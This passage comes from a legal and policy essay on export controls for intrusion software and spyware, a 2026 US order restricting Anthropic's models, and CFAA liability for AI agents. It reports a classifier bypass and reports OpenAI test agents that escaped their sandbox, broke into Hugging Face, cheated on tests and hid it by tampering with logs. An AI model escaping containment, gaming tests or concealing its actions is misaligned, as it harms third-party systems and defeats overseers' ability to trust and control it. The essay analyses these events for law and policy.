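Under these rules the researcher can email her notes to Berlin without a licence. If her friend worked at a state research institute in Saudi Arabia, she would need one. She can share the notes without a licence with a Chinese student in her laboratory, unless the student is acting for the Chinese government, but not with an Iranian student. The guidance also describes a security professional who trains the staff of a partner company in a country of national security concern and learns that a few local officials will attend. ACE would cover the company's defenders, but the trainer would need a licence because of the officials.

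Whatever the destination, ACE is unavailable if the supplier "knows" or has "reason to know", when sending the item, that someone will use it to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without the permission of the owner, operator or administrator. Commenters asked whether "reason to know" was a lower standard than knowledge, and Commerce answered that the two phrases have the same definition, according to WorldECR (2022). That definition includes awareness that such use is highly probable, which officials can infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts.

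The rule's mental element is close to the wilful blindness that courts apply in patent cases, and well below the intent that the Supreme Court required in *Cox*. A seller who ignores a customer's talk of reading his former wife's email would lose the exception, while one who sells the same product to a hospital's own security team would keep it.

Many testing products are exported under the encryption exception, so the condition would have been easy to avoid if it had appeared only in ACE. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022) explain in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* that the final rule added the same restriction to the encryption exception to close this potential loophole.

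ACE is the most carefully drafted rule on hacking tools covered so far, because it considers the recipient and the expected use as well as the product. It is also hard to read. A large firm can pay someone to work through the country groups, but an independent researcher may decide not to send even two pages of notes.

The rules also have a gap that has grown with online services. Under the guidance, export controls cover goods, software and technology but not services, and a tester who runs penetration software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network exports nothing. By the same reasoning, a foreign customer who directs a hosted AI model through a web page receives the results of an intrusion but not the software that produced them, so controls on exporting that software would not apply.

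It is also uncertain whether an AI model would count as a controlled item. Bratus warned in 2015 that the words "specially designed" for the "generation" of intrusion software would cover research tools that write exploits automatically. Cyber-capable models now routinely write exploits, but developers train most of them for general use, and US export law tends not to treat general-purpose software as specially designed. A model that a developer had trained further to write exploits and bypass antivirus software would be much more likely to count as controlled.

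### The exclusion for published material

US export rules do not apply to software or technology that its author has published, which broadly means making it available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. Material presented at an open conference or taught in a university course open to the public qualifies. The rules also exempt unpublished work that an author sends to a conference or journal for publication. The guidance applies the same exemption to tools that deliver intrusion software, so a free, open-source exploit framework needs no licence. A company selling a similar product to selected customers must rely on ACE or apply for a licence.

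This is probably the most valuable provision in the scheme for defenders. It removes most of the problem that Bernstein faced, and it does not depend on a tester's credentials, a manufacturer's consent or an official's opinion of the research. Spyware companies benefit little from it, because their products lose their value once everyone can inspect them.

The exemption for published software gives the least protection to suppliers who are most selective about recipients. A researcher who puts a working attack tool on a public website needs no licence, even though Iran's intelligence service can download it. If she sends the same tool privately to a government agency in Saudi Arabia, she needs one. The law treats the two cases differently because a licence cannot limit the spread of something already available to everybody, and because requiring permission to publish raises the constitutional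 objection that Bernstein made. The case for leniency is weaker when the publisher is making a dangerous capability available for the first time, as a developer might by publishing the weights of a highly capable model.

Confidential work does not get this help. Bratus pointed out that the main source of revenue for leading security conferences is private training, which speakers give to paying attendees, typically without publishing the materials. Researchers also often keep a flaw secret because nobody has fixed it, and the 2017 exclusions matter most for them.

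### The European Union's rule on surveillance

The European Union added the intrusion controls to its own list in 2015. After continued reports of European spyware in the Middle East, the European Commission proposed stronger rules in 2016. Member states and the European Parliament took almost five years to agree on them, and the resulting regulation, 2021/821, took effect in September 2021.

The regulation keeps the Wassenaar items and adds a control on unlisted surveillance products. It defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if its national authority tells it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights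 or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intended use through its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

The added control covers tools built to watch people covertly, which is closer to the harm that prompted the 2013 change. Most defensive products, such as tools that scan a company's network for flaws, fall outside it even when they use an attacker's techniques. But the exporter's duty depends on what its own checks turn up, which gives it a reason not to check very hard. National authorities make the licensing decisions, and some are stricter than others.

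In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece licensed Intellexa, a group of spyware companies, to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. The Greek government confirmed this a year later. Predator was plainly the kind of product that European lawmakers had in mind, and Intellexa had applied for a license as required. The system failed because Greek officials approved the application.

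### Whether spyware sales fell

Nobody has good figures for spyware sales before and after 2013. Contracts are secret, governments publish little about licences, and a fall in one company's sales may only mean that its customers went elsewhere. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment found that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or phone-forensics technology between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 had bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. Israel applies the Wassenaar list through its own law, so the supply came largely from a country that already had the controls.

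Licensing did cause problems for the two best-known European sellers. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company needed separate permission for each sale outside the EU. After researchers found FinFisher spyware on a website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters, journalists and rights groups filed a complaint in Germany. Prosecutors there investigated the spyware's makers over a contract worth about €5 million to supply Turkey's intelligence service. The companies became insolvent in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with exporting the software without a licence.

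The United States has had more visible results with a different instrument, the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that threaten US security or foreign policy interests. Exporting American goods or software to a listed organisation requires a licence, which officials usually refuse. Commerce listed NSO, the maker of Pegasus, and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, in November 2021, and four Intellexa companies in July 2023.

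Within weeks of the NSO listing, the credit-rating firm Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could sell cyber products from 102 to 37. In 2022 NSO dismissed about 100 employees and replaced its chief executive. The listing was not the only cause, because newspapers had published a large investigation of Pegasus the summer before it, and Apple and WhatsApp were suing the company. But the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology in July 2022 after the White House objected, which the investigation and lawsuits do not explain.

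Sandvine, which makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic, is the clearest case of a supplier changing its conduct. Commerce added it to the Entity List in February 2024 for supplying Egypt's government with technology to monitor and censor the web. By October Sandvine had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more, and Commerce took it off the list.

Listing individual suppliers such as NSO does not restrict researchers who have exploits, which was the defenders' worry about the 2015 proposal, and it requires no definition of intrusion software. The drawback is that officials can list a company without a trial, on evidence the public may never see. Listing also works best against a company that needs American products, customers or lenders and has a reputation to protect. Intellexa spread its business across several countries, and researchers found new servers for its Predator spyware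 in 2024, months after the US Treasury had added financial sanctions.

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had acquired control of it. The Entity List restricts what Americans can send to a listed company, but not whether they can own it.

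## The 2026 US export order against Anthropic's models

Under the Commerce Department's guidance on intrusion software, a company that lets foreign customers use a program on its own servers is not exporting it, because the program never leaves those servers. On 12 June 2026, however, the department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two AI models that it served over the internet. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and did not restore general access until 1 July.

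### One model in two versions

Anthropic had itself warned about these abilities when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said that the model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan a general release. It gave the preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. AISI's tests supported the claim about the model's abilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that the preview finished AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts.

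Well before June, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 companies access to the preview (Uren, 2026, *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*). It made no such objection to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which any customer could use and which AISI thought might be better at hacking.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who slightly evaded them would still get only low-risk help.

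Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way past the classifiers. By Anthropic's account, they essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A hospital's security team might make the same request every week. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI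 models*).

Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested weaker models on the same code, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested reproduced the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, foreign intelligence services could get whatever the order denied them from a Chinese company.

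### What the letter required

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes it. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered, for example, a German student in Ohio and many of Anthropic's own engineers.

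American customers were still entitled to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) estimates that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Commerce normally controls a product by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item and takes effect at once. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal grounds:

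- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual support to the fear of diversion, but it found no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The risk that Russian military intelligence will obtain a model is a poor reason to deny it to a bank in Toronto, unless officials think the supplier cannot tell the two customers apart.

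The government never published the letter, and its wording is public only because Bloomberg obtained and printed a copy. Lutnick named the risk of diversion but did not give the facts behind it. On 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked for the technical evaluations, the reason for treating Fable and Mythos differently from other models with similar abilities, the conditions for lifting the order, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies.

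### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule to reach foreign nationals inside the United States. The rule applies to disclosures of technology or source code, and under it the Boston researcher would have needed a licence to give her notes to a German student.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, dangerous answers the model gives, and any use of the running model. The rules fit some of these much better than others.

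| Person | What the person receives | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer in Anthropic's US offices who works with the weights | The model itself | Good, as a deemed export |
| A German student in Ohio who puts questions to Fable 5 | Answers | Poor, since the student never sees weights or source code |
| A bank in Toronto that uses Fable 5 over the internet | Answers | Poor, since Commerce has not treated remote use of software as an export |
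| A foreign user who obtains instructions for building intrusion software | An answer that may itself be controlled technology | Arguable, but the letter controlled the models and not particular answers |

Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code, and the opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote use. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that the department lacked that power.

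The government's best reply is that letting foreigners use a model gradually hands it over through distillation, in which a rival developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, answers with an analogy to ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not count as disclosure, the possibility of distillation should not either. Distillation also takes enormous numbers of questions, so it would justify limits on bulk use much better than a ban that stops a student from using the model for homework.

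The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exemption for published software, which protects free exploit tools. That argument looks weaker because the millions of people who could use Fable 5 had no copy of it to pass on.

No court has ruled on the government's legal theory for the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The government could still send the same letter to another developer.

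### Approved partners first, then everyone

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter without naming the organisations. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

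On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, which includes giving the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and providing computing power for joint research. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not say what would count as a breach.

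Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

### A voluntary framework and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In its opening section, he promised not to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". He gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, run by the National Security Agency, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. In the same period, they were to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to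 show the government such models before release.

Under that arrangement, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned early on that developers might still come to treat participation as compulsory.

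OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first test. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

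Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order against Anthropic turned the voluntary arrangement into a licensing system. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its two best models is unlikely to refuse a nonbinding government request. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), an official had also told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would need to go through the government before release.

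Critics often call this licensing without a statute, which is only partly true of the letter to Anthropic. The 2018 act lets Commerce require export licences, and the dispute is over whether it covers remote use. The criticism is much stronger for GPT-5.6, because no law required OpenAI to ask permission to sell a model to Americans. Just Security pointed out that the June order invokes no statute that could support mandatory permits, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose them. But if a developer agrees to a request, there is no mandate for a court to block.

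Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still left open which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI, which tests American models before release.

### The defenders who lost access

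For two weeks, the organisations that had Mythos 5 for defensive work could not use it. On 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Rozenshtein noted that because the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, it could have kept the model from some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

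Allied countries fared worse. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users there lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for international Glasswing partners. For those 18 days, a German firm could import a penetration-testing product under License Exception ACE more easily than it could use Fable 5, even for tasks unrelated to security.

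It is hard to say how much damage this did. Defenders could fall back on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the interruption was short. Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned about dependence. If a country's critical infrastructure relies on American models, Washington can remove part of that country's cyber defence in an afternoon. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup, which would probably mean relying more on Chinese developers.

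The new classifier may hinder defenders more than the shutdown did. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. The shutdown ended on 1 July, but the restored model came with the extra refusals.

### Speed and discretion, or published rules

Officials who learn that a widely used model will help attackers cannot wait months for public comments on a rule, because anyone who finds a bypass can post it online for every customer to use. Some of the evidence may come from intelligence sources, and a precise public threshold would show rivals what American agencies can detect. A mistaken shutdown of a hosted model can also be reversed, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Uren adds that policymakers do not yet understand what these models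 change, but he concludes that they should watch for a while before regulating, not that they should act by letter.

Anthropic accepts much of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It added that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent such bypasses entirely.

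The strongest reason for published criteria is that without them, nobody outside the government can tell whether a decision was based on safety or favouritism. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic for months over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president using unreviewed discretion to approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

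Secrecy can also leave the government less informed. A developer that expects a shutdown after reporting a weakness has a reason not to report it, and the June order came after one of Anthropic's partners had reported one.

Some of the conflict is avoidable. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Officials could also act immediately and give reasons to a judge afterwards. Lutnick's letter set no deadline and provided for no review by a judge, the same gaps that led the court to reject the encryption rules in the Bernstein case. A developer would still have to persuade a court that serving a model is speech, which is harder than making that argument for a student publishing source code.

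### The model and the system around it

Riegler and colleagues argue that the government restricted the wrong thing. Amazon's researchers had tested a model with a particular prompt and task, and officials treated the result as a property of the model. In practice, an attacker uses a model inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and checks its work.

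Researchers built a bug-hunting system around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, to measure what each part contributes. The system also had pattern-matching rules, a hand-written collection of exploits, and a tool that detects memory errors in a running program. It found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the handmade parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and it cited the right line of code for only two. Almost all of the system's success therefore came from the parts around the model. But the flaws were planted and the exploits written in advance, so the result may not hold for unknown flaws.

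Two other findings address that weakness. Riegler and colleagues cite an experiment called AgentFlow, in which a program that automatically improved its own harness used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. That took 192 graphics processors running for a week. Uren describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older models and a harness to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. Provos is an expert, though, and he was looking for bugs already known to exist.

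The model still matters a great deal for the hardest work, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. With their safeguards off, the strongest closed models took full control in about 20 cases on average, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in none. Riegler and colleagues themselves call restricting access to a model necessary but not sufficient. The problem with the June order is that it relied on a finding from much easier work, which weaker models did just as well.

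Counting successful jailbreaks is also a poor guide to danger. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues used five copies of the small model to send 225 attacks to each of two older models. An AI judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a researcher who read those answers found usable harmful content in none of them. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. Only one person read the answers, but automated graders using a published scoring method also found far more harmful answers from GPT-4o than from Claude.

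Since the controls ended, Anthropic has been drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. A finding scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a similar harness within a reasonable time. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero. Officials will want to check the scoring themselves, because Anthropic helped write the scale after the government punished the company. But the scale at least addresses the question that the June letter left unanswered.

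Riegler and colleagues would place the duty to assess a hacking system on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. In their experiments, that was the person who built the harness. Neither the export order nor the EU's AI Act clearly covers that person. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used mostly open-source tools but organised the agent's work in a new way. Withdrawing a model would have interrupted them until they connected another. A licence requirement on the harness would have been no easier to enforce, because US export rules exempt software that its author has published.

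## The AI Agent Accountability Act and US hacking law

In July 2026, days after the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, an AI developer's own agents broke into a third party's computers. Export controls restrict who may receive a model but do not settle who is liable for such a break-in. The incident led two senators to propose amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

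### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had relaxed their safeguards because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses to attack. The models ran in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a third-party program that relayed requests to the internet. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models found a flaw in that program on 9 July and used it to reach the open internet. Two days later they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

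Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They were trying to cheat on their tests, and they spent days hiding it by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort.

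Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026), it cut off the intruder on 13 July and three days later announced that the intrusion had involved about 17,000 actions with little or no human direction. OpenAI publicly took responsibility some days after that. Its staff had been investigating on their own and had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they learned that their agents were the attackers when they heard that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials.

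OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Teams first saw misaligned agent activity in late May but raised no alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August described several such warnings, including signs that models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

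More incidents came to light over the summer. OpenAI found that the same agents had breached four other services, and when reporters asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, whether there might be more, he answered, "There could be, yeah" (Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026)). Anthropic reviewed its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Its staff had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. By the end of September, the known targets of the companies' models included government websites.

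### Access that nobody intended

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession. But an employee who did these things would have had a guilty mind, and it is hard to find anyone at OpenAI who had one.

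The basic CFAA offence requires intentional access without authorization. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to leave the sandbox. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, as saying he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

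Charging the company instead of its staff does not avoid the difficulty. US law holds a corporation responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, so an employee must first have committed one. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes that courts treat an AI system as an employee when a firm controls it and benefits from what it does. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on its precautions, so a firm with an excellent sandbox would be as guilty as a firm with none if its agent got out.

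Cohen and colleagues argue that the CFAA's clause on recklessly causing damage could apply to a company that sets a highly capable model to exploiting software with the safeguards deliberately off and any route to the internet, because the company is taking a known risk. But the clause requires the access itself to be intentional, and only the damage can be reckless. It therefore fits a company that meant to enter Hugging Face's servers and was reckless about the damage it caused there.

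They also cite the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep its agents out of them. The precedent would be more useful against a company that gave an agent internet access without safeguards.

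Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that no company has that excuse after a second, third or fourth incident. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), though he agrees that a victim or prosecutor should now find it easier to show that the harm was foreseeable.

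Kajunju's argument is probably stronger for recklessness than for knowledge. A developer that has seen agents escape from a few tests among thousands knows that the next test is risky, but it doesn't know that an escape is practically certain. It would have knowledge in the full sense if its monitoring showed an agent inside a stranger's server and its staff let the agent continue. OpenAI's missed warnings fall between those cases, and a good deal would depend on who saw the activity in late May and whether they understood that it reached outside the company.

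Politics may affect charging decisions as much as doctrine does. President Trump's June executive order also told the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it could not change what prosecutors have to prove. TechCrunch, quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), suggested that the Justice Department might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer than one in the United States.

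Hugging Face did not sue either. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

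### Which person does the accessing

Within days of Anthropic's disclosure, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in a case about a much less dangerous agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account with the user's password and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site and tried to block it. Perplexity got around the block by not sending the label that a browser uses to identify itself. Amazon sued under the CFAA, and a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, largely because the visits had continued after Amazon expressly withdrew permission.

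The Ninth Circuit rejected that order. As Techdirt explains the ruling, a person, not an agent, "accesses" a computer under the statute, and the difficulty is deciding which person. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so it does not finally decide even Amazon's claim.

A lawyer for OpenAI could cite the decision to argue that a company has not accessed a server merely because its software has, while a prosecutor could cite it to argue that someone must have accessed the server. In Amazon's case, a shopper had asked for the visit. In the Hugging Face incident, the closest candidates were the staff who started the test, but they had directed the agents at a practice target.

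The reasoning is more favorable to developers when a customer directs the agent. If a customer tells a hosted model to break into a bank, the customer is the obvious person to treat as having accessed the bank's computers. The developer could then be liable only as an accomplice, which the Supreme Court's recent cases make very hard to prove.

### What Hawley and Murphy propose

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing at which Ohm and Painter testified. The next day, 1 October, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Public accounts from that week rely on the sponsors' summary and do not reproduce the bill's text. They also differ on whether the senators had introduced it. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced the legislation. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*,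 wrote that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The fullest description is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. On that account the bill would amend the CFAA in three ways:

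- An operator, meaning whoever runs an agent, would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running one that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face both kinds of liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and it had not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and the state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit the statute's hacking offences, attempt them or conspire to commit them.

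As summarised, the operator rule seems to require recklessness by the software, which has no state of mind. The drafters presumably mean that the operator must be reckless about what its agent will do. The standard for developers raises a more important doubt. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the same bill as making AI firms liable for "reckless design". A developer that never thought about the danger would escape liability under that standard, but not under the summary's "should have known" standard.

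Civil liability raises another drafting problem, because the CFAA bars suits for the negligent design of software. A developer's failure to restrain an agent that it should have known could hack is very similar to negligent design. If the bill left that exclusion unchanged, developers sued by victims would rely on it.

### The sponsors' argument and Ohm's

Hawley treats an agent as a product. He told the hearing that companies that make one recklessly should be responsible when it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, a principle he put as "if you break it, you pay for it". Murphy emphasizes punishment, arguing that hacking is a crime and that executives whose products cause damage might have to go to prison.

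Ohm's testimony supports the need for a new law more clearly than it supports this bill. He thinks existing law already gives victims and regulators some recourse, including state negligence and product-liability claims and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. He praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations, but told Liu that the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law" in the meantime, and that criminal statutes written for human offenders raise problems about intent. He proposed that Congress let people sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. For deaths, physical injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, he favoured strict liability, which would go well beyond the bill.

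### A developer's own agent and a customer's misuse

The bill reaches some events much more easily than others. The table applies it, as the sponsors summarise it, to four of them.

| Event | CFAA now | Operator under the bill | Developer under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful, since nobody intended the access | OpenAI, if its staff disregarded a known risk | OpenAI, unless its sandbox and monitoring were reasonable |
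| A hospital's security agent strays into a supplier's server | Doubtful, for the same reason | The hospital, if it knew the agent might do this | Depends on the limits the developer built in |
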